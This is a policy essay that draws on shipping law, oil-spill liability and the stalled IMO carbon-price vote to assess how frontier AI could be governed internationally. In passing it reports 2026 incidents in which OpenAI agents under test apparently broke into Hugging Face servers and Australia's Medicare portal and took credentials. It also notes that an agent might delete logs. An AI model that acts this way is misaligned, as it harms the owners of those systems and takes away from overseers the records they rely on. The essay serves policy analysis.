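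OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of documents released to the Australian parliament:

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
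| From that record to OpenAI's email to Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The public learned of the breach later that month from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. By then one of the agency's officials had said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without the government's agreement, so the government, like the developer, had a reason to keep quiet.

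Australia set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. Australian officials could compare their own server logs with OpenAI's account. OpenAI held the records of the agent's reasoning and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also apologised and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

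### What a casualty code would have changed

An exact copy of the shipping code might not have required an investigation of either incident, because neither caused a death, the loss of a ship or severe damage to a coastline. An AI code would need a lower threshold, such as a model gaining access to someone else's computers without permission. Both incidents would have met that threshold, and investigating them would have been worthwhile because agents might get into a hospital's computers next time.

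In the Medicare case, a duty to notify without waiting for all the facts could have eliminated most of the 29-day delay between OpenAI's record and its email. The Code also requires each government to give the IMO contact details for its investigators, and a similar list would have kept the email out of a general inbox. But no duty to notify could have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the breach.

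Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information", which is the Code's rule. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. The monitoring probably sped up that notification more than the policy change did.

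Australia would also have had a right to take part in an American investigation, or could have led an investigation itself. It would not have had to rely on OpenAI's offer of evidence.

In the Hugging Face case, the code would have changed little about notification, because OpenAI told Hugging Face soon after finding the link. It would have changed the investigation much more. An independent American body would have chosen the questions, so the company under investigation could not have excluded parts of its own conduct. That body could have asked why nobody acted on the warnings in May.

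That body would still have depended on the developer's records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A law could give investigators these powers, but they cannot recover a log that the developer never kept or that an agent deleted. Developers would therefore need to start storing logs where their models cannot alter them before any accident.

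Commercial secrecy would also remain a problem. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report included more than 100. Investigators with legal powers could read everything, but a rival's government might also qualify as substantially interested and ask for the draft report. The United States could easily cite the phrase "as far as practicable" to refuse.

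A ship also sinks at a known position, but the agents took passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. An AI code could give rights to any state whose people or public services suffered harm, but governments might not know which states qualified until the investigation was well under way.

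### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is meant to include a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

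President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent afterwards announced an AI agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The incident channel has had no publicly known result.

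The two sides also have to decide what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be likely to trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's.

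Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, Washington could not have warned Beijing about a breach like the one in Australia, which only OpenAI knew about for weeks.

### Who pays for an oil spill

The Torrey Canyon was registered in Liberia, owned by a Bermudan company and chartered to an American one. After the 1967 spill on the British and French coasts, the owner asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one remaining lifeboat. Britain advanced its claim by having a sister ship arrested in Singapore, and the British and French governments eventually settled for £3 million.

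Governments responded with the 1969 Civil Liability Convention and replaced it with a stronger version in 1992. It makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable, so victims must prove that the oil caused their losses but not that the owner was careless. The few exceptions include war and damage caused entirely by someone else's deliberate act. In return, the convention caps what the owner pays, unless the owner caused the spill intentionally or recklessly.

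The cap depends on the ship's size. If State B's tanker measures 60,000 gross tons, it is:

4,510,000 + 631 × (60,000 − 5,000) = 39,215,000 SDR, or roughly $55 million

If losses exceed the cap, a fund financed by oil importers can raise total compensation to 203 million SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $280 million. Some countries belong to a further fund that pays more.

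A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must be insured up to its liability cap, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. State B issues a certificate confirming the cover. State C must ensure that every such tanker entering or leaving its ports is insured, even if State B has not joined the convention. In that case, a state that has joined can issue the certificate.

The cap makes the risk easier to insure but can leave victims with far less than they lost. After the Prestige sank, about €172 million was available under the conventions, but Spanish courts later put the losses at more than €1.5 billion.

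### Liability for AI accidents

No similar treaty protects the victims of an AI accident. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it would probably have to show negligence, since American computer-crime law generally requires intentional access and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Australia has been considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws.

The EU's new product liability rules come closer. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. But companies and government agencies cannot claim under them, and they do not cover a model that its developer is still testing internally, because it is not on the market. The rules would have helped neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

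Strict liability would suit accidents in training and testing, because the developer decides what its agents can reach and is the only one who can monitor them. It is harder to apply when a customer deliberately uses a model to attack someone. An exception like the one in the tanker convention would free the developer from paying, even if its safeguards were poor. A treaty could limit that exception to developers that met the common safety standard, which would give all developers another reason to comply.

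### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers have been trying to limit what they might owe. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower.

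An insurer sets a price by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size, then adding its costs and a margin. It can learn something about break-ins and data leaks from ordinary cyber insurance, but it has almost no data on catastrophes.

If six developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, they accumulate 30 developer-years of experience. By the same 3/n rule that applied to clean safety tests, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the annual risk per developer is below about 10 per cent. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected annual loss per developer could be anything from almost nothing to $1 billion, which is a tenth of the hypothetical developer's revenue. A cap of $500 million on each claim would reduce that upper figure to $50 million, which the developer could easily afford.

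Even these figures hold only if the risk stays the same from year to year, but developers keep replacing their models. Many claims could also arrive at once, because a flaw in a popular model could harm customers everywhere on the same day, whereas a storm affects only the ships in one area. Insurers already face this problem in cyber insurance, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks.

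### Proof of cover as a condition of sale

A government could still require proof of insurance before a developer sells a frontier model in its market. American experience with tankers suggests that this can work even if insurers are reluctant. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, the United States passed its own liability law and required ships to prove that they could pay for spills. The main shipowners' insurers refused to sign the guarantees, so new companies formed to provide them, and tankers kept coming to American ports. But AI insurers would lack the kind of record those companies had, with decades of oil spills to help them set prices, so an AI requirement would have to start with a modest cap.

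The policy would need to cover the developer's internal testing as well as the models it sells, because both of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. An insurer could insist on secure logs and outside audits before offering cover, much as ship insurers normally require a ship to be in class. But insurers, like auditors, would depend on a few very large clients, so the government should set the minimum conditions itself.

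For larger losses, developers could share the cost. Each American nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. It would cover a serious cyberattack, but no pool could compensate for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the developers might not survive it to pay.

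Regulators should also confirm the cover directly with the insurer. In 2025 Norwegian police were investigating Ro Marine, a company suspected of selling fake insurance documents to tankers, including ships in the shadow fleet. A port that checked only the certificate could have let those tankers in without real cover.

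## Which governments would agree, and what happens when a major one refuses

Governments can use trade threats against a proposed rule as well as an existing one. In 2025 the United States used them at the IMO to oppose a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions that most voting countries had approved. By December 2026 the IMO still had not adopted the charge. A treaty on frontier AI could meet the same resistance, because President Trump has rejected international control of AI and most of the leading developers are American.

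### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel emits per unit of energy. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units". Bloomberg Government's *How Trump Pressured Nations to Delay a Carbon Tax on Shipping* (2025) puts the possible charge at $380 a ton. The money would go into a fund that helps developing countries clean up their shipping. The rules would cover ships above 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 per cent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

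In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the framework and 16 oil-producing states voted against it, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Supporters included China, India, Japan, Brazil and all 27 EU countries.

Approval only sent the text to an adoption vote, which the IMO planned for October. The framework would amend Annex VI of the pollution treaty MARPOL, and only 108 of the IMO's 176 members had ratified that annex. According to ENGINE's *US ramps up pressure but hope lingers at the IMO*, only those 108 could vote on adoption, and two-thirds of those present and voting had to be in favour. Supporters had won 80 per cent of the votes cast in April, so they had reason to be confident.

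### American threats and the vote to adjourn

In August 2025 Rubio, Lutnick and two other members of Trump's cabinet attacked the framework as a global carbon tax. Their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* said the United States would not accept an environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it. On 10 October, days before the adoption meeting, three cabinet members promised to fight the framework by "imposing costs on countries" that supported it, according to AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025). gCaptain reported that the options they listed included barring those countries' ships from American ports, restricting visas and sanctioning officials. The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) also lists tariffs and port fees.

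The United States has a small merchant fleet, so it has little weight under the IMO's tonnage rules. Its threats relied on its market and its ports. Port states enforce IMO rules by controlling entry to their ports, and the United States used that control to stop the IMO from making a rule.

Nine diplomats quoted in The San Juan Daily Star said the Americans used their most forceful language with smaller or less powerful countries. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* reports that European officials said American negotiators had threatened individual delegates with personal consequences. The State Department called the accusations of bullying false. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told AFP he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years.

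On 17 October Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* gives the result as 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight countries absent. If four countries had switched sides, the motion would have failed. China and India voted to postpone, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. All six had supported the framework in April.

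The American campaign probably changed some of these votes, but nobody can say how many. Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose a carbon price, and Singapore argued that governments needed more time. Delegates also argued about procedure. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reports that many governments wanted to require explicit acceptance instead of the usual tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent.

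### A majority short of two-thirds

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The committee refused. At its meeting that spring, 59 countries supported the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, as Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports. Ten of the supporters had abstained in October and five had been on the other side, so American pressure had lost some of its effect.

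But 59 out of 110 is only 54 per cent. If the same countries had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed about 74 votes, depending on how many of them had ratified Annex VI. Even after adoption, parties can defeat a MARPOL amendment by objecting, as they can under SOLAS. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the State Department counts Liberia and Panama among its partners. With a few other large registries, those two could have reached the half of world tonnage needed to block the framework.

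Another week of talks in November ended without an agreed text. Several delegations now argued that Annex VI could not contain any compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The committee met again on 30 November and used 4 December, the day it had reserved for the adoption vote, for more discussion.

It came away with a weaker text from the chair of the talks, which will probably be the basis for negotiations in 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes:

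- The two limits become one, which splits into two at some later date. The text gives neither the date nor the new limits.
- A company whose ship misses the limit could invest in projects that reduce shipping emissions and keep the returns, so it might profit from missing the target.
- The earliest start moves from 2027 to 2029.

The original framework is technically still under consideration, as Schuler notes in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026). World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries still support the framework's two-tier target and fund. Tonga warned that the compromise only postpones the main arguments to the next session.

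### A carbon price and a safety test

Major powers regularly accept binding IMO rules that cost them little, such as the SOLAS amendments of May 2026. A carbon price, however, would move large sums between countries, and several of its opponents sell the fuel it would penalise.

A duty to test AI models looks more like a SOLAS rule than like the carbon price, since it exists to prevent accidents. But most of its cost would fall on companies in the United States and China, much as the carbon price would weigh on oil exporters. The United States could also put more pressure on governments over AI than over shipping, because it could withhold chips and models as well as threaten tariffs.

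Industry support would help but might not be enough. Before the December meeting, a coalition of 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework, partly because they feared a patchwork of national and regional rules, but governments still failed to agree. Some AI developers are now asking for international rules too, and their own government may be harder to persuade than their rivals are.

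The framework also shows that early support for a rule may not last. China and India supported approving the rule, then supported postponing it six months later, after the United States had given governments more to lose by supporting it. A government that signs a general statement on AI has not yet had to make that kind of choice.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched at the United Nations on 21 September, is the broadest recent statement on frontier AI. It has three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an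 international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The text of the Call is more cautious than the demand for binding government oversight described in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). It describes testing as mandatory without saying which law would require it, and it asks governments only to explore a new institution. The Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it also specifies no thresholds. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls but said the situation required practical solutions.

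Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Call at its launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. The Call remains open to others.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were not on the launch list. Only eight of the 27 EU countries signed in their own name. The list therefore overlaps little with the group of middle powers whose markets LaForge and Orr want to combine. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates did sign, although both opposed the Net-Zero Framework. Their record on a carbon price is evidently a poor guide to their attitude to AI rules, which do not threaten their oil exports.

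### Singapore's framework convention

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN that governments should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets general principles and creates institutions, and governments add specific duties later in separate agreements called protocols. He also suggested an international body to set technical standards for AI, giving the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples.

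Balakrishnan wants tests before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thinks it is too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He argued that every country, including those without advanced models, should have a meaningful say. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework on AI at the same meeting.

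Singapore depends on trade with both the United States and China, which may be why it prefers a process that includes them. It has also offered some practical help through its AI Safety Institute, whose work OpenAI highlighted in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted so far

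The United States and China have each signed general statements on AI, but none of these obliged a government to do anything. In 2023 both countries and 26 others signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). In Seoul in 2024, the United States signed a ministerial statement recognising that frontier models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. China is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

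The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised international efforts that promoted burdensome regulation and promised to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that govern AI. Trump's September 2026 attack on any "globalist scheme of control" fits that policy. His administration has preferred to deal directly with companies, as in the voluntary White House accord, and bilaterally with China.

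In the same month as the American plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises common standards and helping developing countries share in the benefits of AI, which could appeal to governments with no frontier developers. But China's published plans describe a forum for cooperation and do not give it the power to inspect developers. China can therefore support global governance without accepting foreign evaluators in its laboratories.

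Nothing in public shows that the US–China dialogue and its planned incident channel have led to talks on common tests.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN already has two bodies that a treaty process could use. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and other participants. The panel assesses evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

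The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The majority could easily override American objections because the panel imposes no costs on anyone. A majority was not enough for the emissions charge, which would have imposed costs.

The panel could still make a treaty easier to negotiate. If American and Chinese scientists agreed on what a test result means, their governments would have one less issue to settle. The panel has published its first thematic brief, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has invited experts at frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. But the panel has no power to demand results that a developer keeps secret.

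### What the developers want

In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Within days, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports both statements and notes that the two companies were preparing to list on the stock market, which could increase the pressure on them to put profits first.

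More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers then signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case governments ever need them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

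The signatories disagreed about what those tools should be. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

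OpenAI's September post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* favours shared technical standards without mandatory licences. This approach could work for testing methods and incident reports, which developers can adopt without anyone's permission. It fits less well with the company's June proposal for an organisation that can slow development, because such an organisation needs some way to tell a developer to stop. A licence is the most obvious way, since the regulator can suspend it.

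Governments have good reason to welcome this support but should not let it determine what the rules contain. A company loses much less from a slowdown that also binds its competitors than from stopping alone, and large developers can afford compliance teams that smaller rivals cannot. Six companies signed the White House accord when it had no penalties, but they may be less enthusiastic about a treaty that lets an inspector delay a release.

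### Three routes to a treaty

Governments could start with the two countries that matter most, with those that are already willing, or with everyone.

| Route | Who could start it | Whom it would bind | How it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US–China agreement | The two presidents | Both governments and, through their laws, most frontier developers | One side refuses or later withdraws |
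| A coalition of willing states | The EU and other signatories of the Call | Member states, and foreign developers that sell there | The United States persuades members to leave one at a time |
| A framework treaty with protocols | The UN General Assembly, perhaps at Singapore's request | States that ratify it, with few specific duties until they join a protocol | Major states join the framework but stay out of the protocols |

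### A US–China agreement

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over 100 other countries later joined the treaty. France and China refused and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the countries with the largest arsenals had stopped.

A US–China agreement on AI would similarly bind the most important countries first. Each government could enforce it on its own developers without needing market penalties.

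When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, each could detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from far away. Neither the United States nor China can watch the other's developers test a model, and a company's internal use of AI is even harder to observe. Under an AI agreement, the two governments would have to accept inspections or rely on reports they cannot easily verify.

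The United States and China also have opposite reasons to be wary. Trump thinks the United States is well ahead, so he may think a common rule would hold it back. Balakrishnan said in New York that China had missed the industrial revolution and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again". Beijing could see a limit on capabilities as a way to keep China in second place. Both governments should find a duty to test models and report incidents easier to accept, because it would change the gap between them less.

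Even a signed agreement might not last. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. The president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon it just as easily. Other countries would have no say in rules that affect them. Australia, for example, might learn of a breach of its health system only if the US government chose to pass on the report.

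### A coalition of willing states

Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines in October 1996, after UN talks had produced only weaker limits. They signed the treaty 14 months later, without the United States, China or Russia. More than 160 countries eventually joined. Leaving out the countries that objected made the negotiation quick and kept the ban strict.

But the coalition shrank around the end of 2025, when Finland, Estonia and Latvia withdrew because they wanted landmines as a defence against Russia, which was outside it. All three have signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. A coalition on AI could come under similar strain if its members believed the rules left them with weaker models than their rivals.

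A coalition based on the Call would also lack the two main home states, the United States and China. Its members could regulate their own developers, but they could reach OpenAI or DeepSeek only by putting conditions on sales in their markets. Without large markets such as Japan and India, they would have less leverage.

The United States could repeat its tactics from the IMO and approach members individually. Small countries would be the easiest to sway, and the EU might also split, since Greece and Cyprus broke with the other EU countries in the vote to adjourn. The coalition would be less exposed to this pressure if it relied on existing laws. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act without another vote among governments, whereas the United States could pressure every government whose vote a new treaty needed.

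Since 2024, the EU's carbon market has required shipping companies to pay for emissions on voyages to and from EU ports. That charge stayed in place despite the deadlock at the IMO, and the prospect of more regional charges is one reason shipowners want a global rule. European AI rules could give developers a similar reason to ask Washington for an international standard, though developers could just as well ask Washington to attack the European rules.

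### A framework treaty with later protocols

The ozone and climate treaties both began as frameworks but had very different results. Governments adopted a general ozone convention in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals. The protocol took effect in 1989, and every UN member eventually joined. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. Its Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for wealthy countries in 1997 but did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified it, and China had no binding target.

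The ozone and climate treaties had much the same structure, so structure cannot explain why they fared differently. The ozone protocol had American support, and the chemicals it covered came from a small number of producers that expected to sell substitutes. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Cutting greenhouse gases, by contrast, would have affected almost every industry.

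Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, particularly the small number of companies. But an AI treaty lacks American support, and a developer cannot simply sell a safe substitute for its most capable model. The Protocol would still be a good model for updating an AI treaty. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The change needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and it binds all members without new ratifications.

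A universal process would give the most countries a voice and be the easiest for China to support in public, but it would also be the slowest. Even the successful ozone process took nearly four years to get from its framework to its first binding limits. If governments began negotiating an AI framework in 2027, they could still be writing the first protocol in the 2030s, with only general promises in force until then.

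### Whether to wait for the country that refuses

Any of these treaties would need a rule on how many states must join before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires 44 named countries to ratify it, including the United States and China. Neither has, so it has never taken effect. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 countries and took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

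An AI treaty that could not take effect without the United States would give it a veto, much as voting by computing power would. If the treaty took effect without the United States, developers in member countries would have to follow rules that their American competitors could ignore at home. Drafters could reduce this problem by having different duties start at different times. Incident reporting and the sharing of test results could begin once 10 or 15 states had joined, since these duties would burden members little. Limits that put members at a serious disadvantage, such as a cap on automated research, could start only after both the United States and China had accepted them.

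A coalition of willing governments seems the best place to start while the United States refuses, because its members can agree on tests and exchange incident reports without anyone else's permission. They should leave the agreement open to the United States and China and keep its first requirements close to those in existing American state laws, so that a later American government could join without rewriting much of its own law. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a useful precedent for starting work before full membership. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations even though the treaty is not in force.

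The AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 is the next obvious chance to negotiate such a text. Governments could prepare by asking each supporter what it would do if the United States threatened tariffs. The Net-Zero Framework's supporters had to answer that question only days before their vote.
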